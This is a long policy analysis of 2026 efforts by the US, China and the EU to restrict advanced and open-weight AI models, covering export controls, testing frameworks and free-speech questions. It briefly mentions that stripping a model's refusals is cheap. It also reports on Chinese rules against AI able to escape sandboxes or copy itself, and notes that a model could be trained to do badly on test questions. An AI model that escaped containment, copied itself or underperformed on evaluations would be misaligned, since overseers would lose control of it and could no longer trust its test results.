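The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less formal. At the government's request, the company released it on 26 June to about 20 companies, each approved by officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not this much control. The company objected that such a process kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, and said the process should not become the long-term default.

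CAISI then ran more tests, and on 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that release decisions were entirely up to companies and that the 2 June order barred mandatory licensing.

The official described the law accurately, but OpenAI had good reason to accept a request it could legally refuse. Two weeks before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models off the market with an unexplained letter.

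### Some users turn to models nobody can switch off

The restrictions gave businesses a new reason to use open models. Oren Michels, who runs the start-up Barndoor AI, told Dawn that a product built on a single leading model becomes much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear. Haitham Mengad, a co-founder of the music company Stems Labs, said losing Fable 5 had made him see open models as an alternative.

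At a G7 summit lunch in June with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. He said this would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that depended on them.

The figures are less clear than the anecdotes. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined traffic share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. But the restrictions began on 12 June, so they can explain only the end of that fall. Open models were also already cheaper, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, the same week customers were looking for a replacement for Fable 5. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they chose a service that makes switching easy.

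Chinese developers gained most from this shift. The National Law Review put their models at about 61% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2026. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* put their share among business customers at 45% to 46%. An order meant to keep an American model from foreigners had given some of that model's users another reason to try Chinese ones. This worried officials who wanted American companies to lead, and some of them turned their attention to the Chinese models.

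### The July letter

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights within days. The following week, the White House accused the company of distilling an American model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". The legal site Lawfare listed other measures reportedly under discussion, including liability for American companies that host Chinese models. The government might also add Moonshot AI to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot be supplied with certain American goods without a licence.

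On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. He described the purpose as protecting investment in American AI, which calls for different measures than stopping cyberattacks does. A rule that keeps businesses from buying a cheap Chinese service could protect American revenue even if criminals kept copies of the model.

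Technology companies answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking the government to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories at first, and the number later passed 230. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined later. These accounts do not list Anthropic as a signatory.

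Many signatories had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* pointed out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and that many backers wanted to reduce the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret, because *The New York Times* reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI could consistently favor restricting only Chinese open models, but the letter opposed broad restrictions on both Chinese and American ones.

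Writers with a less obvious stake also opposed a ban. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compared a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blamed for higher prices, and warned of retaliation. Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China. It said that universities, start-ups and foreign governments that cannot afford to depend on closed models would build on Chinese open models instead.

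This argument is strong against a rule that binds only American developers, but weaker against one that treats all open models above some level of danger alike. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticised the letter's supporters for not considering the second kind of rule. It agreed that banning open models was a terrible idea, but argued that open developers, like closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

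*The New York Times* also reported that the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds rather than impose a blanket ban. The Decoder noted at the time that even Kimi K3 was far behind leading Western models at hacking. That was a good reason to doubt that any open model then available was dangerous enough to ban, but it became much weaker in late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

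A ban on one model can also quickly become outdated. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and anyone can fine-tune either and publish the result under another name. Officials would have to decide how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. A ban based on a list of file names would miss altered copies, but extending it to every model derived from the original would cover thousands of harmless variants, including small ones that a business had trained to sort its post.

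### Open models stay outside the August framework

The order of 2 June had asked officials to create a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. On 4 August they described the system to companies at a closed meeting in the White House. They did not plan to publish the text, so public accounts come from people they had briefed.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. The government may examine such a model for 30 days before release. During that time, the developer must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs.

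The framework excludes open models, whether American or Chinese, and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the exemption covered Chinese developers. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relying on American reports, described it as covering American ones.

The exemption might not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the system to open-weight models and had told the companies so. Xinhua said exempt models might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability.

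Fudan University published an explanation of why the US government had treated closed and open-weight models differently. A company such as OpenAI controls its weights and decides when to release a model, so officials can test it first. They cannot do this once many people have downloaded a model's open weights.

The developer of an open model loses control of the weights on publication, but until then controls them as completely as the developer of a closed model does. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. An American developer could submit an open model for 30 days of testing as easily as OpenAI could submit GPT-5.6. The test would be more valuable for the open model, because its developer cannot correct a mistake once the weights are published.

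Chinese developers are a better reason for the exemption. The system depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and China does not care about that. The government can still test Chinese models without their developers' help. CAISI and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were released. They could inform American defenders but had no power to delay the release.

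GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both began as hosted models and became open-weight models days later. Under the reported definition, a model that an American company released this way would be closed at first and then open, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether it would need testing. Taken literally, the exemption also favours a developer that gives up all outside safeguards over one that keeps them.

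Secrecy made this harder to judge. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the thresholds, the models covered and the partners who would get early access had not been made public. The June order lets officials classify the tests and lets the director of the NSA decide which models are covered. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them. They seem to have less reason not to tell companies which kinds of ability would bring a model under review.

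Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the light approach. He said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. Ten days after the meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By November the government was again considering restrictions on open weights.

### Anthropic's position and the charge of self-interest

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models, so the August exemption was a setback for him. He was not calling for a blanket ban. Even after Commerce had disabled Anthropic's best models, the company maintained that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It asked for a process set out in law that would rest on clear technical grounds and apply equally to all leading developers.

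Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. The Decoder noted that cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices, and the reported private lobbying made Anthropic's public position look more self-interested. Amodei had also suggested that Chinese models violated US rules, which is a separate complaint from saying they are dangerous.

Anthropic has a commercial motive for its position, but the proposal would also put its own models under the same review, and the company already knew how damaging a government order could be. The consequence for a model whose developer refuses to take part matters more. A public warning alone would make the proposal far milder than Anthropic's critics feared. But if American companies could not use untested models, Z.ai and Moonshot AI would have to submit to review by American officials or lose those customers,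 and the testing rule would work much like a ban.

Officials would also have to test an open model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, before deciding whether the model crossed a threshold.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responded to a different critic of open models, who had called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones. The article argued that he had misunderstood how markets create value. It recommended that the government abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools could spread, and address misuse through the companies that provide access to models.

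### Where a restriction could take effect

A government can act before a developer publishes a model's weights, or afterwards through the companies that host models, supply chips or use models commercially. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepted that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argued that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. *Responsibility follows control*, from dri.es, divides responsibility after publication among the developer, the site that distributes the weights, the team that fine-tunes them and the company that builds them into a product.

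| Point of control | What the government could require | Effect on copies that already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Testing, a delay or a licence | None |
| Hosting sites and cloud companies | Removing files, refusing to run a model, or checking customers | Makes them harder to find and run, but leaves private copies working |
| Chips | A licence to export them, with conditions on their use | May make large-scale use more expensive |
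| Commercial users | Bans on government purchases, sanctions or legal liability | Stops use by organisations that obey the law |

One organisation can hold every copy of a model's weights only before they are published. Delaying publication could give software makers time to repair flaws, and refusing a licence could keep the weights private altogether. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests existing systems on which such a licence could be based, including the approval of aircraft designs, the staged approval of medicines and the rules for preventing nuclear accidents.

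The United States can require a licence from an American developer, but it has little power over one in Beijing. Under the unenforced 2025 rule, the government claimed authority over advanced closed weights trained anywhere in the world on facilities built around American AI chips. Even if Commerce rewrote the rule to cover open models, a Chinese developer could publish without a licence and accept the legal consequences. An American licence requirement alone would then delay American models while the most capable Chinese ones remained available.

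An order to an American hosting site or cloud provider would be much easier to enforce. It could remove the most convenient download and stop customers from renting a ready-made service. This would hinder people who lack the skill to set up a large model themselves and slow the spread of newly published models.

American officials acknowledged that they could not realistically remove or block models that people had downloaded and were running privately, Open Source For You reported. If the roughly 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month represented 100,000 separate copies, deleting 99% of them would still leave 1,000, and anyone holding one could put it on a foreign website.

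Barring cloud companies from offering the model might also make some attacks harder to trace, because a determined customer could run a private copy that nobody monitors. Requiring the companies to check customers and keep records would let them continue to monitor use, though a criminal could choose a less careful host abroad.

Chip controls work more slowly. Training the next large model takes far more computing power than running an old one, so a chip shortage could delay future open models but would not affect the weights of GLM-5.3. In January 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case. It required nine certifications, and cloud companies receiving the chips had to promise not to transfer weights trained on them, according to National Law Review.

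Enforcement of U.S. chip export controls is uneven. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* described an emergency fix in June for a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries, but said another involving chip factories remained wide open. The Commerce Department had also reversed its policy before. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chips in April 2025, which led the company to take a $5.5 billion charge, and allowed them again that July.

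Chip controls would do little to stop one criminal from using a published model. GLM-5.3-Flash fits on two B200 chips, which anyone can rent by the hour. The controls could do more to hinder an organisation that wants to run thousands of agents at once, because it would need many chips throughout the attack.

Among users of open-weight models, the government can most easily influence companies that need its contracts or fear its penalties. It could refuse to buy products that contain a listed model, or make American users liable for breaking sanctions. Axios reported that in August the administration was still negotiating limits on the use and purchase of Chinese models, separately from its testing framework.

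Such limits can take effect quickly. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A month later a court temporarily blocked parts of these measures. A bank or military supplier would probably stop using a restricted model long before a court decided whether the restriction was lawful.

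Restrictions on commercial users reduce a Chinese developer's income and protect government systems from a model that officials distrust. But a ransomware gang would not obey them, so criminals would keep the model while defenders might lose it. If GLM-5.2 had been banned, for example, Hugging Face's security team would have had to find another open model during July's break-in.

Practical questions about a ban were still open on 4 November, when Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma published *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers 2026). They asked what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own digital systems without another's permission. Other governments had seen in June how quickly Washington could withdraw a hosted model. Many of them had chosen open-weight models as the alternative,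 and a ban that covered open weights could threaten that choice.

### Whether weights are speech

A restriction that works in practice could still violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If publishing weights is speech, courts may apply strict scrutiny to a law against it. The government would then have to prove that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. If weights are more like a machine part than speech, the government would have much more freedom to restrict their publication.

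Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A person who opens GLM-5.3's files sees billions of numbers and cannot read an argument in them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* similarly concluded that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

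An essay in Lawfare took the opposite view of language models, arguing that the models themselves have a claim to protection as "pure speech" because they are built from human expression and represent expressive activity. The author admitted that this was contestable and did not think it put AI beyond regulation.

In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) started instead with what a model writes. He argued that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should respond. This is a good argument against a law that dictates what opinions a model expresses, but it is less convincing for an exploit, which takes control of a computer whether or not anyone reads it.

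Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* took a middle position. It argued that a chatbot's opinion about the Beatles is not a message from one person to another, since the chatbot's developer and user may both disagree with it. But it acknowledged that some laws about models, weights or outputs could still violate the First Amendment.

The reason for a restriction may therefore matter as much as the legal status of the weights. A court might apply a less demanding test to a law that delayed any model able to write complete exploits for a browser, because that law would concern what the model can do to a computer. A law that banned a Chinese model for repeating Beijing's view of Taiwan would target a viewpoint, which American courts almost never allow. A government that gave both reasons for the same ban would weaken its case.

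The closest precedent is the export control of encryption software. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export it, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule because he wanted to publish his source code. In 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled that the code was expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The court later withdrew that decision to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. The case helps a programmer who publishes readable code more than a company that publishes weights.

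Courts had not settled whether model weights are speech by late October, when Vagle (2026) published *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. He argued that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections from the start, whether or not weights are speech. A government that included them would have less to lose if a court later ruled against it.

The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court ruled that such a board must decide within a short, fixed time. To forbid a film, the board must go to court itself and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. In other cases the Supreme Court has also required clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence merely because they dislike the applicant.

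A system for open weights that followed these rules might give officials 30 days to test a model. They would publish the kinds of ability that justify blocking a model but keep the exact test questions secret. To stop publication, they would have to show a judge what the model could do with its refusals removed, and how much that added to what available models could already do. If they missed the deadline, the developer could publish the weights.

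The June order against Anthropic would have failed nearly every part of that standard. It took effect the same day, gave no detailed reasons and did not involve a judge. The August framework has a fixed 30-day period, but its thresholds are secret. While the framework remains voluntary, this secrecy is mainly a problem of trust. It would become a serious legal weakness if the government made the framework compulsory and extended it to open weights.

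Z.ai, a Chinese company acting abroad, could probably not challenge a ban on GLM-5.3 under the First Amendment. But an American researcher who wanted to download the model might be able to, if courts accepted Barthold's argument that people have a right to receive information regardless of its source. The government would then have to justify the ban to its own citizens.

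## 2026: China and the European Union set rules that reach open weights

The US government has little power to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, but the Chinese government could. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls that cover the weights of the country's most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

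### What China gains from open weights

Chinese developers were mostly catching up with American ones and had to win over foreign customers who had little reason to trust them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing weights and architectures earned them trust, worldwide use and a known brand, but meant giving up revenue. A foreign business can run a downloaded model without sending data to China, which removes a common objection to Chinese suppliers. The business also uses its own chips, which Chinese developers are short of.

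The Chinese state has gained influence. On 18 September, Zhang Li, an assistant minister of commerce, announced that people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, according to 羊城派's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). This figure does not measure the number of users. GLM-5.3, a popular release, had about 410,000 downloads in a month, so the total must include many models and many repeated, automated downloads.

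The government also uses open models in its diplomacy. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, the state news agency Xinhua described such models as affordable tools for less developed countries (*China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). China would lose much of this benefit if it banned the publication of weights.

### The draft of 16 October

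China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology keep a list of controlled technologies, the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (current edition 2025). Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and they need permission to export those listed as restricted.

MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts 6 prohibitions and 17 restrictions among those 23.

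According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the main prohibitions cover AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. They also cover models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and advanced agents for military, government and critical infrastructure systems.

The restrictions include AI that finds software flaws, some chip designs, and the core technology of the most advanced large models. Core technology means the weights, but also important intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture designs, and methods for training and running the model efficiently. A large model falls under this item if it meets any one of three tests:

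- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations, known as floating-point operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Press reports differed on whether a model had to meet more than one condition to be controlled. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size test as applying to models trained on "important data", a category below core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, ChinaTalk and Colville all treat the three tests as alternatives and the use of important data as a separate ground for control. Their reading is more reliable because the law firm and ChinaTalk went through the annex item by item. A model can be exempt from the data rule if, for example, the important data was already lawfully public, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the other tests still apply.

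President Biden's 2023 executive order also used the 10^26 figure, and California later adopted it. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is much harder to predict because the draft doesn't specify a ranking and lets officials consider overall performance, a specialised skill, how often people use the model, safety, training efficiency or other factors.

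### Which ways of reaching foreign users need permission

The ministry answered questions about the draft the same day, and ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduced its answers in full. How a restricted model is treated would depend on whether the technology itself leaves China.

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
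| As a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| From the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Inside, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| As weights delivered to a foreign customer | Inside, with a licence |
| As a new open-source release | Inside, with an automatic licence |
| As weights or papers already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

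Beijing would let foreigners use hosted models freely but control the transfer of model weights. This is almost the reverse of the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from using two hosted models whose weights never left Anthropic's machines.

The ministry promised that open-source releases could go ahead almost as soon as the developer reported them. Colville said the key question was whether this would mean extra paperwork or a new means of control. The ministry might later attach conditions to the automatic licence or take longer to grant it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal noted that officials had not defined "lightweight version" in detail in the draft, so a developer cannot rely on calling its product one.

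Officials cannot grant licences for prohibited technologies. If they decided that a new general-purpose model was good enough at writing malicious code to count as one, its developer could not legally publish the weights.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the size test

Both models' weights are already public, so the draft would not affect them. The table shows what would happen if their developers wanted to publish them for the first time after the rules took effect. It includes the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

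| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion, over the limit | About 744 billion, under | 320 billion, under |
| Training operations | Under 10^26 | Under 10^26 | Under 10^26 |
| Top-ten place | Not needed | Possible, for hacking | Uncertain |
| Would it need a licence? | Yes, because of its size | Only for its ranking, its skill at finding flaws or its training data | Only on the same grounds as GLM-5.3 |

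The size test covers only Kimi K3, although GLM-5.3 is the more dangerous of the two large models, at least for hacking. A rule based on parameter count would also have treated GLM-5.3 like GLM-5.2, which has the same base model and number of parameters but is much weaker at hacking.

Among models from the same period, size is some indication of general ability, which is presumably why the draft uses it. ChinaTalk considers total parameters a better measure of the leading Chinese models than the number of training operations, because these models use only a small part of their network at a time. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and could stop just short of 2 trillion.

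A size limit is also a weak guard against misuse, because it singles out the models that the fewest criminals could afford to run privately. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs about eleven B200 chips, while GLM-5.3-Flash needs two.

The ranking test and the separate items on hacking come closer to measuring danger. GLM-5.3 did well enough in hacking tests that officials who wanted to cover it could probably find grounds to do so, but they would still have to decide whether a general programming model counts as a technology for finding security flaws. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the prohibitions on AI for cyberattacks and malicious code also refer to uses involving critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. It's unclear how that applies to a model whose hacking ability isn't limited to particular targets.

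### Registration begins at once

The consultation ran until 15 November, but the registration requirement took effect on the day the notice was published. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, even if they had already begun the transfer. The requirement applies when they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add further cases. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) also warned companies that registration already applied, although the rest was a proposal.

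Registering is less demanding than getting a licence. A company identifies itself and the recipient, and states the country, the technology, its purpose and its expected value. ChinaTalk noticed that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which could mean open releases. It found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration system. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license.

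On 22 October, six days after the notice, an account belonging to China's state broadcaster announced that the leading developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, as ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported. This is some evidence that registration can be quick, though the government had good reason to process two well-known companies quickly and publicise the result.

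Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the consultation, so the draft did not stop releases by leading developers. It may have encouraged them, because the final rules would exempt models that are already public. ChinaTalk expected this exemption to give companies a reason to rush out models that would exceed the limits.

### Security, advantage or bargaining

The ministry gave security as its reason. It said that AI had to stay under human control and that technology for generating malicious code could help "non-state actors or malicious entities" attack critical systems, as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* worded it. The prohibitions on hacking technology fit this explanation well.

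The rules for large models do not fit well with the idea that the government is mainly worried about misuse, since such a government would be stricter about publishing weights than about selling them privately. Publication is the only route that gives the weights to criminals nobody has identified, yet the ministry promised to approve it almost immediately. Delivering the same weights privately to a known foreign customer would need an ordinary licence.

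Protecting a technological lead better explains the difference. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture can still keep its training code, data and methods private, and the draft covers much of that knowledge. The registration rules also apply when a Chinese company comes under foreign ownership. ChinaTalk connects this with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. Under the new rules, they could treat a similar sale as an export, wherever the company had moved.

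A bargaining motive is harder to prove from a rule's text, but there is a precedent. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, Beijing added algorithms to the same catalogue, according to The Straits Times. A Hong Kong commentary, HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), welcomed the October draft as a bargaining chip to match American controls on semiconductors. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia saw the draft as a response to Western demands for control over key technologies, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The ministry denied targeting any country.

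Officials may not see these motives as separate. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. Beijing could also use a licensing power adopted for other reasons to hold up exports if relations with Washington got worse.

### What the EU lifts for open models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It lifts some of these duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is so advanced that it could do serious harm across the EU.

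| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
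| Test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The exemption makes sense for paperwork, because anyone can examine a model whose weights, architecture and instructions for use are public, but publishing them does not make a dangerous model less dangerous. The Act's preamble says regulators particularly need early notice when a developer plans to release a powerful model as open source, since safety measures are harder to apply after release.

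To qualify, a model must have published weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because anyone who sells access to it needs a commercial agreement. The guidelines allow proportionate safety rules, and Z.ai could try to defend GLM-5.3's security review as one, but the review requirement depends on a company's revenue as well as its line of business. GLM-5.3-Flash qualifies because it has a plain MIT licence.

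### How the 10^25 threshold works

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Chinese figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its test results or number of users.

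A common estimate of training operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training corrects the weights.

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10^25 operations after

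10^25 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot AI reported training Kimi K2, a much smaller model from 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is very likely above the European threshold but well below the Chinese one. GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters and would need about 93 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold, six times as many as K2 used. It is probably below that threshold, even though Anthropic's researchers had built a Chrome exploit with it. The Commission would have to designate such a model to impose the stricter duties on it.

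### Weights published abroad

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, and order them to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. Developers of models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

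A Chinese developer that offers its weights to Europeans is subject to these rules even if it charges nothing. But the Commission may find it hard to collect a fine from a developer with no office, assets or customers in Europe. It has more influence over one that sells there, and Z.ai had begun to offer its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, which also serve European customers.

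An order to withdraw a model could stop the developer from distributing it and discourage European businesses from using it, but it would not affect copies on private servers. The Act also puts little pressure on people who alter models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computing power. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

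The European rules can therefore have the most effect before release, by making a developer test the model and deal with what it finds. They could also lead a developer to exclude Europe from the release. Meta's licence for Llama 4 already denies people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models.

### Countries that depend on other people's models

Businesses in India have built products on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reported that China's draft export controls made these businesses less certain about future releases, overseas deployment and commercial use. The copies they already have will keep working.

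They could lose access to the next version. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every four months, as some estimates for 2026 suggest, a country that kept the same model for a year would fall behind by a factor of eight. That matters for defence as well as business, because the country's attackers might have newer tools.

The exemption for hosted services is of limited use to these countries. An Indian bank could still send requests to a server in China, but many businesses chose open weights to avoid doing that. The American alternative had looked unreliable since the June order against Anthropic. The Chinese government was now claiming some control over the weights that businesses had adopted to be independent of the US government.

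According to Shivam, Colville told the *South China Morning Post* that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Any cloud company can host a model without a partnership once its weights are public, so the risk is greatest for models that a developer licenses privately or wants available on foreign servers on the day of release.

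Access might also come to depend on a country's relations with China. The Chinese ministry promised to ease exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted. Poorer countries could benefit, but governments that rely on easier exports have a reason to avoid disputes with China.

One way to reduce dependence on any single supplier is to have more of them. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which developers including France's Mistral AI and India's Sarvam pool research, data and computing power to build open models. Because Nvidia is an American company, the coalition spreads the dependence across more suppliers but does not end it.
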